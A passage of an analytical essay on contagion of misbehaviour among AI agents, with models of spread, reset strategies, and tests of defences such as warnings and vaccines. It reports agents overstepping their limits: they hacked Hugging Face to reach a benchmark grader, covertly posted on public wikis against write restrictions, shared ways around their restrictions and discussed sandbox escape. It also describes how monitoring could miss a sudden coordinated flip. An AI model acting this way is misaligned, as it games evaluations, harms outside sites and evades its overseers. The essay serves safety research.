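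This sequence comes close to resetting all the agents and emptying the store at the same time, yet a message board returned within a day. A few hours later, another agent started the board that the attackers would use. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same server, and realised that it could ask them for help through directory names. It did not know about the board other agents had started earlier that day.

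Three hours after the new board's first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. Tens of thousands of agents were running, but only those that explored the cache could see the board, and these usually had impossible tasks.

The evidence about the wipe is less independent than the evidence about what followed. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the outside investigators to look only at 7–13 July, while OpenAI's own report covers the events before and after the attack. The investigators say their formal review period began on 26 June, but almost all the data they reviewed came from 7 July or later.

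### Deleting pages from a public wiki

In the other incident, agents used a store that anyone could read. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, a reconstruction by four researchers, describes agents doing a timed web-research task who were allowed to read the internet but not write to it. They still found a way to post on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the previous decade. They used it mainly to share answers and ways around their restrictions. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's.

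Published counts of their posts differ because they cover different sites and periods. The reconstruction found about 18,000 posts on several sites, most of them on DSEWiki. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*, by Seetharaman and Satter, reports more than 15,000 edits on DSEWiki. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) counts about 13,000 edits in the week from 16 June. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* mentions 3,700 names, but this is not a count of agents, because agents chose their own names and could use more than one.

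Deleting pages did not stop the agents from posting. A moderator cleaned up the wiki on 2 June, just over a week after agents began posting there, but two weeks later they were making nearly 1,900 edits a day. When the moderator deleted more pages in June, agents made backup copies where they expected them to last longer. The researchers later recovered deleted pages from the wiki's edit history, so deletion had not removed all the text from the site.

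The activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, the day after visitors from internet addresses linked to OpenAI first appeared on the wiki. The researchers think OpenAI probably intervened. If so, stopping the agents halted the activity, which deleting their pages had not done. Agents posted again on 1 and 2 July, on a different topic, but not after that.

This is consistent with agents refilling the wiki faster than a moderator could empty it, but it does not prove that the surviving pages caused the surge in mid-June. OpenAI may have launched more agents then, or given them tasks for which the wiki was more useful. Other sites could also have kept the messages available. Satter and Seetharaman, in *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms*, report that several groups of investigators each found traces on more than ten further sites.

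### Contagion, common causes and independent discovery

Agents may behave alike because they influence one another, face the same conditions, or find the same solution independently. Wu and colleagues consider all three explanations for how agents converged on the same boards, and note that the incidents do not establish a complete chain of contagion. The best explanation seems to depend on whether an agent was founding a board, using it or joining the attack.

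Common causes and independent discovery best explain why the board returned in July. The old messages were gone, and the founder of the main board did not know of any other board. The agents did share the server and the impossible tasks. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way. According to OpenAI's figures, which Graber cites, no model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 tasks made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

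Once the board existed, agents clearly copied from one another. Their messages on it consistently began with the letters "zz", an arbitrary choice that hundreds of agents are very unlikely to have made independently. But agents that found the board were already looking for ways to cheat, so what they read there did not cause all of their later misbehaviour. To measure the board's effect, a researcher would have to give agents the same impossible tasks and randomly choose which of them could access the board.

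The decision to attack Hugging Face spread from agent to agent, but the agents also had a common motive. Over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board at the time joined the attack. Among 100 that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the grader or access to it, and 25 were acting on a direct assignment from another agent. The agents shared a belief, drawn from the benchmark's published paper, that the grader would check their methods, but OpenAI's version did not check them. In Graber's model, public discoveries drive the rush. Here, such discoveries reached other agents as posts on the board, so a few agents could affect hundreds without reinforcement.

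The published records do not show how much the assignments mattered. Graber proposes comparing agents that arrived at the same hour with the same remaining budget, to see whether those given an assignment by a coordinator attacked earlier or more often. This would require data on who assigned work to whom, which the published timeline of individual agents does not include.

It is less clear how agents found DSEWiki. They had similar tasks and the same restriction on writing, and many could have searched for old wikis that accepted posts despite the restriction. Willison suggests training may have taught later agents where to look. If so, the model's weights would also hold that knowledge, and neither resetting the agents nor deleting every page would remove it. OpenAI says the wiki activity was unrelated to the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers also believe that different groups of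 agents were involved.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, argues that the "zz" at the start of the July messages came from the wiki, where agents had given backup pages names beginning with "ZZZ". This is possible, because OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. But the two messages that Wijk and colleagues quote from the first board of 8 July lack the prefix, which is evidence that not all the agents had learned to use it.

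Neither incident is evidence of hysteresis, because nobody lowered transmission gradually while the same agents kept running. Only 28 of the 684 agents that attacked stopped attacking while they were still running, so most never recovered by themselves. The attack faded mainly because many agents, including its main coordinators, stopped running at the same moment on 12 July, probably ended by an outside process. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

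The return of the board in July suggests that hysteresis was not the explanation. OpenAI had removed the messages and the earlier agents, so the new agents started on an empty server with no earlier outbreak to carry over. Some of them still began to misbehave in the same way within a day. OpenAI had left impossible tasks in the benchmark and a server through which agents could still communicate. Either a few cases were enough to start an outbreak, or the impossible tasks kept producing new cases.

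## How can hysteresis be told apart from other persistence, and what cleans a population?

Hysteresis is present if two populations of the same agents, with the same transmission rate and no stored text, settle at different prevalences of misbehaviour only because they started at different ones. Misbehaviour can also persist because agents never recover or because they keep reading old text. The remedy for hysteresis is one large reset or a temporary break in contact. If agents never recover, someone needs to reset them, and if old files cause relapses, the files need to be cleaned too.

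### Four tests

To tell hysteresis from lag, an operator can raise transmission slowly, lower it again, and then repeat the sweep at a slower pace. With γ = 2.25, the loop should stay about 0.25 wide however slow the sweep, because an outbreak starts at β = 1 and ends at β = 0.75. A loop caused only by lag keeps shrinking as the sweep slows. In the SIS model, its width is roughly proportional to the square root of the sweep speed, so a sweep four times as slow gives a loop about half as wide. The fast sweep by De Marzo and colleagues would need such a repeat to distinguish the two. If agents never recover, prevalence doesn't fall at all when transmission is lowered.

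Automatic resets can hide a lack of recovery, so the operator should switch them off during the test or count them separately. In the model by Wu and colleagues, an affected session can end through self-correction or through outside containment, and only self-correction shows that agents recover by themselves. An agent that causes no harm hasn't necessarily recovered, because it may have tried to cause harm and failed, or run out of time.

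Starting identical populations at different prevalences avoids the problem of sweep speed. At β = 0.8 and γ = 2.25, nearly all populations of 1,000 agents that start with 10% affected should become clean, while nearly all that start with 30% should settle near 44%. In the SIS model, both groups would end at the same level.

The written stores must also be identical at the start. Otherwise a population that begins with more affected agents may also begin with more unsafe text, and the text alone could keep its prevalence higher for a long time. To find out how much the stores contribute, the operator can repeat both tests with stores that stay empty throughout. If the persistence disappears, the text was necessary for it. The persistence could still be hysteresis, because agents that need to read text from two authors to become affected can produce hysteresis through the store. In that case,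 populations with working stores would still settle at two different levels after a long wait.

Comparing how long outbreaks last in populations of different sizes distinguishes collective persistence from persistence in individual agents. The operator should run this test at a transmission rate low enough that small introductions die out, because above the onset threshold even a simple contagion lasts exponentially longer in larger populations. At β = 0.8 and γ = 2.25, with agents that recover after ten minutes on average, an established outbreak should last about two days among 500 agents, a month among 1,000 and 18 years among 2,000. When a simple contagion is slowly dying out, doubling the population adds only a little time, about 23 minutes at β = 0.7 without reinforcement.

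| Test | Hysteresis | Agents that never recover | Written store without reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep transmission up and down, then more slowly | loop keeps its width | prevalence never falls | loop shrinks if old text disappears |
| Start at different prevalences | two final levels | everyone affected, or no change if transmission is zero | one final level |
| Keep the stores empty and repeat | both results remain, unless the store carries the reinforcement | no change | persistence weakens or disappears |
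| Enlarge the population at a rate too low to start an outbreak | duration grows exponentially | no end at any size | duration grows slowly, or has no end if text is permanent |

### Population size in WolfSociety

A population's size can also change how many harmful agents it withstands. In *WolfSociety*, Zhang and colleagues simulated a financial market in which 100 to 2,000 agents exchanged messages over a social network and traded for 30 days. A fixed share of the agents promoted an asset so they could sell it at a higher price. The researchers counted a society as collapsed if, on any one day, harmful messages had spread widely and either prices or liquidity were severely disrupted. They ran each condition 12 times.

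Half the societies of 100 agents collapsed when 4.7% of their agents were harmful. In societies of 2,000, the share was 2.2%, so the number of harmful agents rose from about 5 to 44. An operator who tested 100 agents and assumed the same percentage applied to 2,000 would have estimated 94, more than twice the true number.

Spread from agent to agent seems to have been essential. When harmful messages could travel only one step, the probability of collapse stayed below 50% at every share tested. Doubling the average number of connections lowered the critical share by 1.7 percentage points, but making agents more conformist had little effect. However, language models controlled at most ten of the 2,000 agents, and the rest followed fixed rules. Making those ten or fewer follow rules too hardly changed the results, so the results provide little evidence of how strongly language models respond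 to their peers.

WolfSociety doesn't test reversal. Every run started afresh with a constant number of harmful agents and was classified as a collapse or not by its worst day. A society that recovered the next day would have received the same label as one that never recovered. The steep rise in the probability of collapse is not evidence of a discontinuous transition, since the underlying severity score changed smoothly over the same range. To test for hysteresis, the researchers could remove the harmful agents after a collapse and keep the simulation running.

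### Would monitoring give warning?

Monitoring the rate of misbehaviour may give almost no warning of a sudden flip. The sociologist Mark Granovetter and the economist Timur Kuran used threshold models to explain why riots and revolutions can surprise everyone. In Kuran's version, people hide their opposition to a government until enough others have shown theirs. If AI agents behaved the same way, some would already be disposed to misbehave but would wait for others to go first. The observed rate would then be zero whether a flip was imminent or very unlikely.

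The time a monitor has to react depends on how much the agents' thresholds differ. Suppose that 100 agents have thresholds of 0, 1, 2, and so on up to 99, and that each misbehaves once at least that many others did so in the previous round. One agent joins per round, so misbehaviour takes 90 rounds to spread from 5% to 95%. If every agent instead has a threshold of five, none misbehaves until an outside event makes five do so, and the other 95 follow in the next round. Copies of one model with similar instructions may be closer to the second case. Rounds also pass faster when agents see one another's actions more often, which leaves people less time to react.

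The second population also has hysteresis if agents stop once fewer than five others are misbehaving. Five agents are enough to start the outbreak, but an operator would have to reset at least 96 at once to end it. Even this reset might not last if agents keep misbehaving because they have learned what the others are willing to do. The model describes a possibility that monitoring could miss, but there is no direct evidence yet that AI agents hide such dispositions and wait for one another.

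In the reinforcement model, an outbreak also speeds up as it grows. At β = 1.05 and γ = 2.25, prevalence takes about three and a half hours to rise from 1% to 5%, then only two and a half hours to rise from 5% to 50%. A monitor that raises an alarm at 5% therefore leaves little time to investigate.

Following individual cases can give an earlier sign. In a nearly clean population, each spontaneous case starts a chain that averages five cases at β = 0.8 but 20 at β = 0.95. Lengthening chains therefore indicate the onset threshold is near, even while prevalence is low. Chain length can't be used to predict an event that affects many agents at once. It also can't be used to estimate γ, so short chains don't mean that a large outbreak would end by itself.

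### Resetting agents a few at a time

When hysteresis keeps an outbreak going, the timing of resets can matter more than their number. In a population of 10,000 agents with β = 0.8 and γ = 2.25, an established outbreak affects about 4,440 agents, and the tipping prevalence is 2,000. Resetting 3,000 affected agents at once leaves about 1,440, which is below the tipping prevalence, so the outbreak dies out.

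Suppose the operator instead resets 1,000 agents every four hours. The first batch reduces the number of misbehaving agents to 3,440, which is still above the tipping prevalence, so the outbreak grows back almost to its old size before the next batch. The operator can perform 6,000 resets a day this way without making lasting progress.

Continuous resets clear the outbreak only if they are fast enough. The outbreak grows fastest at a prevalence of about 34%, when it gains 112 agents per ten minutes. If the operator resets 50 agents every ten minutes, prevalence settles at 42%. If the operator resets 200 every ten minutes, prevalence falls below the tipping point after nearly three and a half hours and about 4,000 resets.

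Going well below the tipping prevalence is safer than stopping just under it, especially in smaller populations. Among 1,000 agents, resetting 250 of the 444 affected ones leaves 194, just under the tipping number of 200, and the outbreak would still grow back by chance about 40% of the time. Resetting 350 would reduce that risk to well below 1%.

### Temporary cuts in contact

If agents recover by themselves, a temporary cut in transmission can replace the mass reset. The cut has to bring β below the persistence threshold and last until prevalence falls below the tipping level for normal contact. In the same example, lowering β from 0.8 to 0.5 for an hour reduces prevalence from 44% to 13%. The operator can then restore normal contact, and the remaining cases die out. After only half an hour, prevalence is still 27%, so the outbreak would return to 44% if normal contact resumed then.

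Stopping all transmission reduces prevalence faster, to below 20% after about eight minutes and to 10% after 15 minutes. A short pause could therefore be less disruptive than a permanent filter, but only if normal transmission is below the onset threshold. If β is normally 1.1, which is above that threshold, a single remaining case can restart the outbreak.

### Agents that never recover and stores that refill

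A pause doesn't help agents that never recover on their own, so they need resets from outside. Stopping transmission first still makes those resets easier, because the operator can then reset the agents in any order and at any pace without any being reinfected. The OpenClaw worm would require this approach, and the operator would also have to remove its instruction from the configuration file that survived every restart.

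If agents use a written store, an operator needs to both clean the store and reset the agents. The operator can prevent a relapse by blocking writes, cleaning the store, resetting the agents and then allowing writes again, in that order.

Finding everything that needs cleaning may be the hardest part. In a survey of defences, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026) conclude that returning to an earlier safe state becomes much harder once agents share memory and pass messages through a network. They suggest dividing memory into parts and limiting which agents can use each one. They also discuss methods for tracing a failure to the agent, message and step that caused it. Without such tracing, an operator may have to discard useful work along with the unsafe text.

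### Warnings against mind viruses

Most tests of defences start with clean agents and measure prevention. In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead an agent to pass them on. The ideas ranged from a love of whales to the supremacy of AI, and some payloads told agents to take actions such as deleting files. A language model repeatedly rewrote each payload, and the researchers kept the versions that spread best.

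In the main test of repeated spread, an affected agent talked with a clean one for up to ten turns each. Neither agent kept the conversation afterwards, but both kept their files. A clean agent that had saved both the payload and the instruction to spread it then met new clean agents. Under the standard conditions, agents with an action payload in the file defining their personality passed it on in 55% of encounters.

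Adding a short warning paragraph about self-spreading patterns of thought to that file stopped the spread almost completely. The warning still worked when the researchers tried to evolve payloads against it. Most of the work used Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so other models might respond differently. Attackers might also find better payloads with another method.

The warning was in place before exposure, so this tested prevention. The warning might work differently in an established outbreak. A warning that blocks nearly all new cases removes the reinforcement as well as the single-contact transmission, so hysteresis would no longer be an obstacle. But agents that had already saved the payload would stay affected unless they noticed it, another agent persuaded them to remove it, or an operator reset them.

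Some encounters suggest that agents can help one another recover. Warned agents often persuaded an affected partner to rewrite its file and abandon the payload. Claude Sonnet 4.6 removed a payload that the researchers had placed in its own file, without needing a warning. If each clean agent persuades affected agents to stop at a rate c, the reinforcement model becomes

dρ/dt = −ρ + (β − c)ρ(1 − ρ) + γρ²(1 − ρ).

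The rate of these cures subtracts directly from β. With β = 0.8 and γ = 2.25, a rate above 0.05 would end an established outbreak. This estimate assumes that a clean agent is as persuasive when most of its peers are affected as it is in a one-on-one conversation, which no trial has tested.

Papadopoulos and colleagues expect that, once a mind virus is widespread, an operator would have to reset most affected agents at once to stop it from spreading again. They did not test this, and the prediction doesn't depend on hysteresis, because above the onset threshold a simple contagion also returns from any agent the reset misses.

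The experiment also supports limiting what agents can write. About 88% of affected agents stored the payload in their personality file, which the program inserted into their instructions at every start. The other 12% stored it in other files and passed it on in only 17% of encounters, mostly because they never mentioned it after restarting. Making the personality file read-only could reduce transmission, although payloads might then evolve to use other files more effectively.

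### Reminding agents of their own traits

Repeating an agent's instructions can make matters worse. In *Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits*, Chang, Luss and colleagues (2026) had groups of three agents play games in which each could gain by betraying the others. In some games, one player was told to win by any means, one was told to value cooperation, and the third had neutral instructions. The neutral player answered questionnaires about traits such as agreeableness and Machiavellianism before and after each game.

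Llama 3.3 70B's Machiavellianism score rose by 36 percentage points after games with the mixed group. When the researchers repeated the model's instructions at every turn, the score rose by 45 points. They then added statements reflecting traits the agent had shown strongly before the game, such as the importance of treating people with kindness. With these reminders, the score rose by only 4 points, too little to distinguish from chance. Across the models and traits, the reminders did better than repeated instructions in 33 of 40 comparisons.

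The effect on behaviour may be smaller than these scores suggest. The reminders came from the same collection of statements as the questionnaires, so they could have influenced the answers directly. The reminders began at the start of each game, so Chang and colleagues did not test whether reminders could restore an agent that had already changed. They also did not test whether a changed agent would affect players in another game.

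### Vaccines and the cost to collaboration

A defence can also make agents less useful to one another. In *Multi-Agent Security Tax*, Peigné, Kniejski and colleagues simulated a chemical research facility run by seven agents, one of which tried to make the others cause an explosion. They compared general safety instructions with "vaccines", false memories of having handled a malicious request safely. In the active version, the agent also remembered warning the other agents.

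According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the facility avoided an explosion in 76.7% of runs without a defence, 83.3% with the passive vaccine and 90.0% with the active one, so the active vaccine cut explosions by more than half. The researchers also tested whether the vaccines made agents less cooperative, by measuring how often they accepted unusual but harmless requests. Agents accepted 87.1% of these without a defence, and 87.5% and 87.6% with the vaccines, so the vaccines did not visibly reduce cooperation on this measure. The safety instructions did worse at combining security with cooperation, and Peigné and colleagues conclude that the two generally trade off.

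These trials tested prevention too, since the other agents already had their false memories when the attack began with one compromised agent. In an established outbreak, a defence that greatly reduces cooperation might be acceptable for the hour it takes to get below the tipping prevalence, even if it would be too disruptive to keep permanently.

### Cures that spread

*Cowpox* (2025) describes a method that is meant to both prevent and cure infection by images like the one in *Agent Smith*. Agents pass one another a specially made sample in place of the harmful one. The paper proves that, in its model of the spread, all affected agents return to normal after enough rounds of conversation. Unlike the trials of warnings, reminders and vaccines, this proof covers agents that are already affected, but it doesn't show that the method would work against a habit that agents learn from several peers.

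A cure might also suppress misbehaviour without removing its cause. *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) argues that an earlier strategy against infectious images makes agents' responses more alike and suppresses the infection only superficially. To check whether a cure removes the cause, researchers could let an outbreak become established, apply the cure until no agent misbehaves, and then withdraw it. If the misbehaviour returns without new exposure, some agents or stores were still carrying it.
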